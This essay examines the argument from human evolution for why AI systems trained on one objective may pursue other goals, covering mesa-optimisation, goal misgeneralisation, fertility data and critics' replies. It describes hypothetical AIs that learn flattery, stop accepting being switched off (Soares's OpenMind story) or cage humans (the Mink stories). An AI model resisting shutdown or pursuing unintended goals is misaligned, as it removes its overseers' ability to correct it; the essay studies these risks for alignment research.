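# Human evolution as a precedent for how learned goals generalise

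## What is the argument from human evolution?

The argument from human evolution is an argument by analogy about how artificial intelligence might go wrong. Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring whichever genes spread best, yet people did not end up wanting to spread their genes. They want food, love, status and children, and many of them use contraception. Some AI researchers infer that a system trained to do well on one measure may end up pursuing something else, and that nobody will notice until the system's circumstances change. Others think that evolution and AI training differ too much for this inference to hold. The argument goes back to essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, and it reached a much larger audience in 2025 through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute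 (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

Sperm and egg donors can have children whom other people will raise, but people don't compete for places at sperm and egg banks the way they compete over higher education. Soares remarked on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that they would if they wanted above all to pass on their genes.

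Soares asks what an observer of early humans could have known in advance about how they would behave. The observer might consider two theories. One is that humans care about reproduction itself. The other is that they care about various things that happen to lead to reproduction in their surroundings, and that they will invent birth control once they have the technology. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will leave more descendants, so the observer cannot tell which is right by watching early humans reproduce successfully. Soares thinks that developers who watch an AI behave well in training are in the same position.

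### Selection and training

Natural selection happens when individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The fitness of a genotype, an individual's genetic make-up, is its expected contribution to later generations relative to its competitors. Suppose that one in ten members of a population carries a variant and passes it on intact. Carriers leave 2.2 surviving offspring on average, while the population average is 2.0. In the next generation the carriers' share is 0.10 × 2.2 / 2.0, or 11 per cent. If they keep the same advantage over non-carriers, they are the majority after about 21 generations.

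Because relatives share genes, inclusive fitness counts both an individual's own reproduction and its effect on its relatives' reproduction. Your child and your full sister each have a one-in-two chance of carrying any given gene variant of yours, and your sister's child has a one-in-four chance. A variant that makes you forgo one child but lets your sister raise three more will therefore tend to spread, since on average it loses 1/2 of a copy and gains 3/4. Writers on AI usually call inclusive fitness "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF.

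A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. Developers pick a training objective, the quantity that training is set up to improve: the error in predicting the next word of a text, say, or a reward for finishing a task. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were a little larger, and moves all the weights slightly so that the error falls. For a single weight the rule is

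new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight).

The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour into the network by hand, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted.

The learned goal of such a system is what it tends to bring about across situations, and this may differ from the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. A developer trains an agent on mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward in every maze, so the reward gives no ground for preferring either. When the trained agent then meets mazes with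 blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may go to the door, or it may steer skilfully to the red object.

The new mazes are out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations met in training. Redness was a proxy, a feature that accompanied the objective during training but not afterwards. The agent's skilful trip to the wrong object is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal out of distribution even though training rewarded the right behaviour. An agent that bumped into walls in the new mazes would have lost its skill rather than misgeneralised its goal.

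*IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a real case from 2022. Researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got the coin.

The argument from evolution compares what selection favoured with what humans want. With AI there is also what the developers intended, which has no counterpart in biology, and they may have chosen a training objective that expresses it badly. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between intention and objective outer alignment, and the match between the objective and the system's own goal inner alignment. The evolution argument concerns inner alignment, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. Soares admits this in the Clearer Thinking interview, using the example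 of a chatbot that is rewarded for users' approval and becomes a flatterer. He says that perhaps the training data really did point to flattery, or perhaps flattery was just easier to learn than helpfulness.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the evolution argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection optimised humans for fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue fitness, as new environments reveal.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.
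4. So a trained AI may, or will, pursue something other than its training objective.

In premise 1, "optimised" need only mean that fitter variants tended to displace less fit ones over many generations, and that this process produced human brains. Selection has no aims, and Soares agrees in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that evolution is not the sort of entity that can want anything.

For premise 2, Soares defends a modest claim that he hopes is uncontroversial, which is that people do not literally optimise for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that does the same job for your genes with more foresight. The offer includes a boost to your attractiveness, in case a love of art was helping you find a mate. Soares would refuse, although a creature that wanted fitness would accept. He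 grants that probably no small change to human psychology would raise a person's fitness dramatically, because selection would already have produced it.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3, since nobody thinks that the two processes are alike in every way. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both processes blindly adjust inner parts to produce a required outward behaviour. They then describe large differences and recommend using biological analogies with care. An early commenter on Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* argues that any method that succeeds in giving AI systems the intended goals will exploit at least one way in which AI training is unlike evolution. If that is right, even a long list of similarities cannot establish the premise, and a difference can refute it only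 if it bears on why humans ended up with goals other than fitness. Testing the premise therefore requires identifying the feature of selection that caused this mismatch and checking whether AI training shares it.

### Possible, likely, unpredictable

The words "may, or will" in step 4 cover conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that a learned goal can differ from the training objective. One case is enough to establish this, and humans are such a case if premises 1 and 2 hold, because a long process of optimisation produced highly capable creatures with goals other than the one it optimised for. But CoinRun shows the same possibility in a trained network. For anyone who accepts that example, the human case adds little support for the weakest conclusion, except that it involves far more intelligent creatures.

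A stronger conclusion is that a mismatch is likely, but a single case is weak evidence of how often mismatches occur. One could support this conclusion by testing many trained systems outside their training conditions and counting how often they still pursue the intended goals. One could also look for a common cause by showing that some constraint led selection to produce proxies and that gradient descent is under the same constraint. The human case matters more to this second approach because it provides a mechanism to look for.

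The strongest of the three claims is that nobody can predict the content of the mismatch in advance. This does not follow from the second claim, because anyone who noticed that all the doors in the maze were red could have guessed what would go wrong. Good evidence of unpredictability would be failed forecasts by people who knew both the objective and the training conditions, or repeated training runs that ended in quite different goals. Human evolution provides neither, because it happened only once and nobody was there to make forecasts.

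In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the question of how bad a mismatch would be from the question of whether one would occur. He notes that people care about their children, which looks fairly close to caring about fitness. An AI might care about human welfare in the same partial way. Soares believes such an AI would still make a poor future, because small differences between goals have larger effects when a capable system pursues its goals hard. He calls this claim more controversial than the claim that people are not fitness maximisers.

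### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky began with human psychology. His November 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* opens with a sentence by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation here is an evolved trait, such as the taste for sugar, that keeps working in the same way after the surroundings have changed. Premise 2 therefore came from an existing field, evolutionary psychology. A commenter on Soares's essay about fitness recalls that earlier biologists often modelled animals as if they maximised fitness, mostly as a handy simplification, and that Tooby and Cosmides then rejected this as a description of how animals make decisions.

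Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection had not built creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. He thought such creatures were possible in principle but did not exist, mainly because evolution is "stupid in an absolute sense". In his account, evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, so the ability to plan developed on top of rewards that older brains already had. The single criterion of fitness therefore "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", a result he was glad of.

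The essay contrasts evolution with a human engineer, who would have written the goal directly into a creature that could plan. On its own, that contrast is a reason to expect deliberate designers to do better than selection did, which counts against premise 3. The essay is not about training AI, so to apply its lesson there, someone had to show that the people who train neural networks are in evolution's position rather than the engineer's.

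Hubinger and colleagues supplied a framework for this in 2019. They consider a learning algorithm that searches for a high-scoring network and finds one that itself searches for plans that serve some objective. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser (they take *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*). The programmers specify the base optimiser's objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-optimiser's, which is whatever led to good performance in training. They illustrate this with evolution, where selection is the base optimiser, human brains are mesa-optimisers, and a decision not to have children is a possible example of the two objectives conflicting. Plants are not mesa-optimisers, because they carry out what selection built into them without searching for plans.

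In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. They use it to support only the weakest of the three conclusions, that a mismatch is possible, and rely mainly on arguments about machine learning. Their concept of a mesa-optimiser is also narrower than that of a system with a learned goal. A mesa-optimiser must represent an objective internally and search for ways to meet it, whereas a system made of many separate habits can reliably bring about an outcome without doing either.

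Soares went much further in the 2022 essay, calling the optimisation of apes for fitness his "central analogy" for the claim that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its alignment (its disposition to pursue what its developers intended). Apes, which could not reason about fitness, ate because they were hungry. Humans eventually could reason about it, but still did not start eating for the sake of fitness. In his parallel story, a fictional company called OpenMind trains an AI in simulated environments to follow stated objectives, accept being switched off and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, but when the system later becomes competent far outside anything it met in training, it keeps its skills and no longer accepts being switched off.

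He says that this will happen "predictably", which commits him to at least the second conclusion. His reason, which does not come from biology, is that many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so training pushes a system towards general competence, while no comparable force pushes its objectives towards the ones its developers prefer. If he is right, this is the kind of common cause that the claim of likelihood needs. But he sketches it more than he demonstrates it, and he concedes that it may not convince readers. He also says in advance that some evidence would not reassure him. For example, he expects language models to answer moral questions well whether or not their goals will hold up later. He admits that this leaves sceptics with little reason to change their minds until it is too late.

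Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster. He says developers cannot let a dangerous system do lethal things and then correct it, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safe training conditions to very different, dangerous ones. He argues that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness well after farming began, when people had technology far beyond anything in their ancestral environment. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* quotes this passage and draws the opposite lesson from the same history.

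By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had closed the gap left by the 2007 essay, or at least said explicitly how they would close it. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's supplement, they write that the people who develop modern AI play the role of natural selection, not that of an engineer. The book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", builds on this. In one of its stories, retold in *IABIED Book Review*, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. The first expects them to care only about fitness, while the second correctly expects a variety of drives that went along with fitness, which humans will go on valuing for their own sake.

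Scott Alexander's *Book Review* goes through another set of stories, about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a vastly more intelligent Mink cages humans and makes them chat all day. As the stories get more complicated, Mink comes to prefer artificial chat partners, then strings of nonsense that set off its engagement detector, and finally angry partners, for no reason anyone could have given beforehand. Alexander takes the point to be that no sensible estimate of how far goals can drift would have included what happened with humans.

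The book's third conclusion, stated with little hedging, is that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", in words quoted by *IABIED Book Review*. The supplement is more cautious in places, where the authors call it only "fairly likely" that an AI built with gradient descent passes through a stage of shallow, squirrel-like drives, though they expect some kind of complication from any method. They also say that if evolution ran again from about the level of jellyfish, it would almost certainly produce different results. That may well be true, but nobody can run the experiment. In the aliens' story, the second alien could not have listed every human desire, but it predicted the general kind correctly because it knew what selection was doing. The story is therefore better evidence that the details are unpredictable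 than that the outcome is.

The quoted sentence also raises a puzzle. If nobody can tell what an AI will want, how can anyone be nearly certain that it will want the wrong thing? *IABIED Book Review* answers with the example of a lottery, where you have no idea which number will win but can still be confident that yours won't. That confidence depends on knowing the odds. Nobody knows the odds for the goals of trained systems, and human evolution can't supply them because it is a single case. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain because they add a further premise, that the goals humans could live with make up a tiny part of all the goals a mind might have. Even someone who grants that premise can doubt that training draws from the whole range. Carlsmith, for instance, is unsure in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current methods produce alien drives at all.

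## Is fitness the right standard, and how far do modern humans fall short of it?

The first two premises of the evolution argument are that natural selection optimised humans for fitness and that humans do not pursue it. Kaj Sotala, who has written at length against the argument, thinks fitness is the wrong standard. In his view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Selection acts on traits, and it favours different ones at different times, so there was never a single goal for people to adopt or abandon.

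### Measure or target

As an example, Sotala imagines selectively breeding peppered moths because he likes light ones. One gene that affects their colour has a light version and a dark version, and every moth carries two copies of the gene. He starts with 100 moths, in which 120 of the 200 copies (0.60) are light, and breeds the moths that look light enough to him. Other factors also affect colour, so some moths with dark copies look light enough to breed. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm.

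| Copies carried | Moths | Share that breeds | Breeders | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The next generation receives 5,400 light copies out of 8,000, so the light version's share rises from 0.60 to 0.675. Fitness appears only when we calculate how many copies each parent copy left, which is 5,400 / 120 = 45 for light and 2,600 / 80 = 32.5 for dark. Sotala finds it strange to describe this as optimising moths for fitness, because he was breeding for lightness, and that is why the light version had the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder selects for will have the highest fitness by definition, and the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating moths.

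Bird predation can favour different moth colours at different times. Light moths were the norm in England until factories blackened some of the cities, where dark moths were harder to see. When the pollution cleared, light moths took over again. By contrast, an engineer who trains a network to classify pictures keeps rewarding correct answers throughout. Sotala therefore concludes that AI systems should be more likely than humans to end up doing what they were selected for.

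Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, seems to restore fitness as a target, because it implies that selection raises the mean fitness of a population. For a species whose generations don't overlap, the usual modern form is

gain in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness.

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of single gene copies, which parents pass on. The theorem holds exactly for Sotala's moths. If a moth's fitness is its chance of breeding, average fitness is 0.80. Each light copy adds 0.25 to that chance, so the variance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.03, and the gain in average fitness is 0.03 / 0.80 = 0.0375. If the moths mate at random, 83.75 per cent of the next generation will look light enough, up from 80 per cent.

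The theorem assumes that a trait's fitness stays constant as the trait spreads, but often it changes. Sotala gives an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so trees become common. But growing a trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, and once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and leave fewer offspring than the bushes did. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, since a trait's fitness depends on how many others have it. It can also produce cycles, as in bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Making the toxin helps the bacteria until all the survivors are immune. They then lose the toxin, and later the antidote, after which making the toxin helps again.

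So evolution does not reliably raise mean fitness. But Premise 1 requires only that fitter variants tended to displace less fit ones. The trees did displace the bushes, because at every stage a tree left more offspring than the bushes around it.

A commenter under Sotala's essay accepts nearly all the biology but doubts that it matters for AI. He says that shifting targets are unusual when a network learns to label pictures but normal in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and especially when several systems learn against one another. AlphaGo, the Go program that trained partly by playing versions of itself, might at first earn rewards for a trick that beats weak opponents. Once its opponents have all learned to defend against the trick, it stops earning rewards. Sotala answers that AlphaGo was still earning its reward for winning, whereas the bacteria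 are more like a program that earns rewards for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

The commenter has the stronger argument. Making a toxin and not making one are both strategies, and in each case selection favoured the one that left more descendants. He also points out that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two moth stories. A breeder can pick a colour at random and then make moths of that colour the fittest. In the wild, the surroundings are set at random, and the moths' colour depends on what survives in them. Another commenter adds that animals in changing conditions have in effect been under steady selection for a rule such as "long fur if it is cold, short fur otherwise", and that one could in principle write out fitness as an enormous rule of this kind. Whether or not fitness counts as the target, we would still have to explain why no brain contains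 that rule, which is a question about how selection builds minds.

Sotala separated two claims that he thought people were conflating. He accepted that behaviour can drift an unknown distance from whatever first favoured it once conditions change, but he rejected the claim that the human record shows a drift so large that the original aim is unrecognisable. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far humans have drifted, which depends on what the drift is measured from.

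### Traits, not molecules

Under selection, heritable traits spread or die out, together with whatever material carries them. In popular versions of the argument, genetic success sometimes means making as many copies of a DNA molecule as possible. A critic of the argument objected in 2026 that this gets the biology wrong. If molecules counted, an animal could easily raise its fitness by duplicating its genome a few extra times in every cell. Animals don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei.

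The correction weakens one of Soares's thought experiments. He asks whether you would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if your children moved from flesh to silicon. He expects you to say no, which would show that loving your children is separate from caring about genes. But if the silicon children inherited your traits and passed them on, then on the critic's view you would still have reproduced in the sense that matters for selection.

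The critic further claims that most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so humans are, to a degree, aligned with the spread of their genes. This is less convincing, because selection works on differences between individuals. Someone's hope that humanity will continue is fulfilled just as well if only their neighbours have children, but the neighbours' gene variants then replace theirs.

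### Fewer children amid plenty

Contraception is the standard illustration of premise 2, and births are easy to count. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). A population needs roughly 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The United Nations puts 131 of the 237 countries and areas it tracks below that level, and about 68 per cent of the world's people live in them (Space Daily, 2026, *More than two-thirds of the world's people*).

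Global fertility may already be below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes work by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who adjust the UN's 2026 figure of 2.23 children per woman for recent birth registrations and get at most 2.19. They put global replacement at about 2.20, a little above the usual benchmark, because of differences in mortality and in the ratio of boys to girls. They acknowledge that a gap of 0.01 is within measurement error and care more about the direction. Very low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries: their 2025 figures are 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia, 1.35 for Iran and 1.51 for Mexico.

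Demographers call the change from large families to small ones the demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes two stages. Fertility first falls from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, a decline that lasted in most of Europe from the later nineteenth century until about 1970. Women then delay their first birth from age 25 or earlier to around 30, and fertility often drops below two. In Sweden, fertility stayed at four to five children per woman until the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Europeans had already been having smaller families for most of a century when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960.

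This puzzles biologists because living standards were rising at the same time, and animals generally breed more when they have more to eat. People in many small-scale societies follow this pattern. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reviews much anthropological work in which richer or higher-ranking people had more children, though the pattern is far from universal. In populations that depend on markets and wages, the link often disappears or reverses.

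*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* sets out rival evolutionary explanations, including two that do not treat small families as good for fitness. The first is that selection never shaped people to choose a best family size, because sex produced children without any such choice until contraception separated sex from reproduction. The second, which the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan developed, gives the main role to wage labour. Parents put money and effort into their children's skills, and in a modern economy there is hardly any limit to how much of this is useful, so they have fewer children and put more into each.

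Some evolutionary demographers disagree with that last step, suggesting that two well-educated children may do so much better than six poor ones that small families leave more descendants in the long run. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why the idea is attractive: children no longer earn their keep, relatives live too far away to help, and skilled jobs require long schooling. If small families do leave more descendants, contraception is a poor example of people departing from fitness.

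### Limiting families before contraception

Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour broke with fitness when modern technology, including contraception, arrived. Sotala replies that people were limiting the size of their families long before that. He relies on *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat children, which reports that foragers generally have fewer children than farmers. A child is a burden to a nomadic group into its teens, whereas a farm child soon starts to work.

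Some parents limited the size of their families after birth. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children to a family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide, often when the mother was not yet in a settled relationship. Infanticide required no technique, because a newborn dies without constant care. The review *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* also mentions a gentler means of limiting births. Where there are many predators, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry a child for longer and so conceive the next one later.

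Sotala infers that sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children. He thinks people also had to want children and want to look after them, and have always weighed those desires against others. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits they had as foragers, before farming. If so, people still weigh those desires as they did then.

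One objection in the comments is that infanticide is a bad substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the strain and dangers of pregnancy. A more basic problem is that limiting births can maximise fitness. A mother who has a second infant while she still has to carry the first around may lose both. If spacing births gave her more surviving children, a creature that cared only about fitness would have spaced them too, and the forager evidence doesn't settle whether people ever departed from maximising fitness.

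It does show that modern couples are not doing something wholly new. But forager populations that lasted for thousands of years must on average have replaced themselves, even though many children died young, and Thailand, with a fertility rate of 0.87, is far below replacement. Modern couples may well weigh the decision to have children as foragers did, but the results are different. This is what the commenter who defended the AlphaGo comparison had claimed, that old drives persist but stop producing their old results in new surroundings.

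### Do small families win in the end?

National averages can't show whether small families reduce fitness. Fitness is relative, so if every couple in a country had half as many children, no genetic variant would become more or less common as a result. Researchers have to compare people within the same population and follow their descendants long enough to see whether the quality of a few children makes up for their small number.

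Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, did this for 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to find all these people's biological descendants up to the end of 2009. For each living descendant, they calculated how many more children that descendant could expect to have, given age, sex and children so far, and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. A granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. The original person's estimated fitness was the sum of these contributions.

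Children with at most one sibling did have better school marks than children from families of seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation, and they went to university more often and earned more. The benefit was largest where the parents were already well off, and some of it reached the great-grandchildren. But it did not lead to more descendants, because coming from a small family brought no lasting advantage in survival, marriage or number of children.

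The cohort members had 1.7 children on average. Their estimated fitness rose in a straight line with their number of children, with a correlation of 0.84, and didn't flatten even among people with the largest families. If the average had been near the best number for long-term fitness, estimated fitness would have peaked at about two children and then fallen. Goodman and colleagues conclude that the best number was far above the actual average, and that in modern societies the behaviour that makes descendants prosperous conflicts with having many of them.

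Parents of six may differ from parents of one in health, or in how much they like children, so we can't tell from the straight line what would have happened if a particular couple had had five more. Sweden also has a generous welfare state, which may protect children in large families. And the researchers counted only direct descendants, which leaves out any help that childless people gave to nieces and nephews. Still, a hidden advantage for small families seems unlikely to have produced a straight line.

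Historical records suggest that the number of children was a fair guide to long-term reproductive success in earlier centuries too, though a rougher one. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used genealogies from two Swiss parishes to estimate how much people born between 1575 and 1735 had contributed to the local gene pool by 1990, about ten generations later. The number of grandchildren was the best predictor. The number of children explained 30 per cent less of the variation but gave an unbiased estimate, so it did not systematically overstate the contribution of parents with large families. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* found a correlation of 0.63 between the number of children and the number of grandchildren among people born there between 1700 and 1920.

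In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) found evidence of a trade-off between the number and quality of children across three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. Having fewer children could have been better for fitness there than it was in twentieth-century Sweden, where nearly every child survived.

According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists long took the modern departure from fitness more or less for granted because fertility was low and childlessness common, and this may be partly why they studied industrial populations so little. The Swedish results give the assumption much better support than it had, at least for one rich country.

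### Individuals, genes or the species

Soares judges how far individuals fall short of the standard of fitness by what they would want. He imagines an offer to kill you and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as atoms allow. A being that wanted only fitness would find this close to the best offer imaginable, but nearly everyone would find it abhorrent. Soares thinks people would object to more than dying, because he would gladly be replaced by something that served his own considered values equally well.

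The test supports the modest form of premise 2, that people are not fitness maximisers. It cannot measure how far they are from maximising fitness, since a parent of twelve and a committed celibate would both fail it. It is also severe, because a person who cared a great deal about fitness and a little about staying alive would fail. An AI that cared a great deal about human welfare and a little about something else might fail a similar test.

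Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, instead judges the success of the whole species by outcomes. He argues that if a typical great ape species counts as a mild success, humans, who now number more than eight billion, have done over ten thousand times better. Hunger, lust, curiosity and other drives led humans to remake the world, and the result was enormously high fitness, so he concludes that any mismatch between those drives and fitness must have had small effects. If intelligence tended to break the link with reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding, and nobody has found any.

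The missing ruins are weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has ever built cities, so we have only one trial, and Cannell points out that we could not be here if our ancestors had failed. His claim that the failure of individuals proves little is better supported, because in many species most individuals never reproduce. Even in the Swiss parishes, long before the fertility decline, 73 per cent of the people whom Young and colleagues followed had no descendants in the local population of 1990, although some of their families had moved away.

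A critic who posts as TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not large numbers. He asks us to imagine a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Suppose, for example, that carriers always have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that everyone's number of offspring falls by up to 20 per cent as the gene spreads. The gene keeps spreading because its carriers always reproduce more than non-carriers. Once everyone has it, average reproduction is 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84 of what it was, so a population that had been just replacing itself shrinks by 16 per cent each generation.

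Another participant thought it odd to measure a gene's success by its share of the population. By that measure, a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. Cannell argued that groups and species compete too, so selection at those levels works against genes like the one TekhneMakre describes. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all of the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. He thinks Cannell has taken an extreme result of a search and declared afterwards that it was the search's goal.

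TekhneMakre is right about how selection works. Selection changes a variant's share only if its carriers' average number of offspring differs from the population's. If farming or medicine doubles everybody's surviving offspring, both averages double and the share stays the same. So a population of eight billion is not evidence that human desires track what selection favoured. When fertility halves for everybody, the shares also stay the same, so the worldwide decline in fertility, though often cited, doesn't show a departure from relative fitness either. Comparisons like the Swedish one do show a departure, because people there could have raised their own share by having more children and mostly did not. One participant in the discussion proposed measuring total body mass instead, which gives the stranger result that humans come second to cattle.

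*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue between TekhneMakre and Cannell, continued the argument and turned from outcomes to motives. TekhneMakre observed that few men take much interest in donating sperm, and that many couples who could easily raise a child avoid conceiving one. Cannell answered that some men have gone to great lengths to father children by donation, unpaid and even at the risk of prison. TekhneMakre accepted these men as counterexamples, along with women who choose to have a dozen children, but thought such people very rare. He also argued that people develop technology because it is useful for almost anything they want, and that the population grew as a by-product because more people survived. He thought that we should learn what people want by looking at what they do when they have the power to choose.

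The history of fertility fits this fairly well. The human population grew rapidly mainly because fewer children died, and as people became richer and better able to control births, they chose to have fewer children. A prediction that the species will fail in future isn't circular if it rests on what people visibly want now and what they do with the choices they already have, though Cannell regards such predictions as circular because the species has not failed so far. The prediction might still be wrong, because fertility has been declining for only some five or six generations, and groups that keep having large families may come to make up more of the population.

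One commenter on the 2026 critique took a position between Soares and Cannell, saying that people do far better than chance at having children but far worse than they could. A creature with random goals would not eat, let alone feed an infant. People do both, and in rich countries nearly all children reach adulthood. Most people also have or want children. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22 per cent neither had nor wanted any. But most people who want children want only a few, and Goodman and colleagues found no sign that having only a few is best for fitness.

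One possible reply, from the same critique, is that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left our ancestors less time for everything else that kept their children alive. Without those other pursuits, there might have been no industrial revolution and far fewer people today. The commenter saw no way to measure this. The argument may be right about the distant past, and it would explain why the urge is no stronger than it is. But it doesn't apply to the Swedes born in the 1920s, who already lived in an industrial society.

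By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan and has no goal for anyone to be misaligned with. He kept the plainer claim that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a creature that tries to do another. The evolution argument needs only this claim from its first two premises, and neither the moths nor the eight billion people count against it.

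Whether to score the species or an individual still matters when Cannell applies his own version to AI. He expects many AI systems of many kinds, most of them imperfect, whose errors partly cancel out as those of individual humans do. He grants that the comparison with the species would fail if one system took over the world by itself. The better comparison would then be a single medieval person who acquired magical powers, and Cannell puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at 50 to 90 per cent.

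## Why did selection produce drives and not a desire for fitness?

Selection has produced no known animal whose only desire is to leave as many descendants as possible and that is intelligent enough to work out the rest. Such an animal would eat because starving animals raise no young, and it would lose interest in food once eating no longer helped it reproduce. The evolution argument applies to AI only if the reason selection didn't produce such an animal also holds for AI training.

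### Executing adaptations

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay opens with Tooby and Cosmides's sentence about organisms executing adaptations, from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). In their next sentence, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* also quotes, they explain that selection cannot adjust an individual organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation. Selection only makes some inherited designs more common than others over the generations, so an animal meets each new situation with whatever worked for its ancestors.

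The taste for sweetness is the usual example. Our ancestors often came close to starving, and sweet foods such as ripe fruit gave them energy, so those who liked sweetness tended to do better. People still like sweetness now that chocolate is cheap. According to the wiki, if taste followed fitness, someone who had eaten too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

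Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, had already argued this against biologists who explained behaviour by its present benefits. One of them, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that animals follow a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as they can, and that their behaviour varies because they apply the rule in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides answer with the case of the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy and later showed no sexual interest in one another. In their view, people have a mechanism that dampens desire for anyone they lived closely with in their first years. Among foragers those companions were often siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding, but in a kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners. Someone who believed in Dunbar's rule would have to look for a hidden advantage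 in avoiding these partners, and Tooby and Cosmides remark that a determined researcher can always construct one.

They use "ancestral environment" to mean a statistical summary of the past conditions that affected a particular trait, rather than a place like the savannah or a period. Each condition is weighted by how common it was and how much it mattered. Each trait therefore has its own ancestral environment, and a change in one condition can disrupt one kind of behaviour without affecting the rest. In this case, raising unrelated children together was enough to make the mechanism against inbreeding misfire.

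One objection is that Tooby and Cosmides confuse how a thing works with what it is for. The chess computer Deep Blue only executed instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it was looking for strong positions. That description fits because Deep Blue scored each position and chose its moves by that score, so it could handle positions its programmers had never seen. Nothing in the kibbutz case suggests that anyone made a similar calculation about how many descendants they would have.

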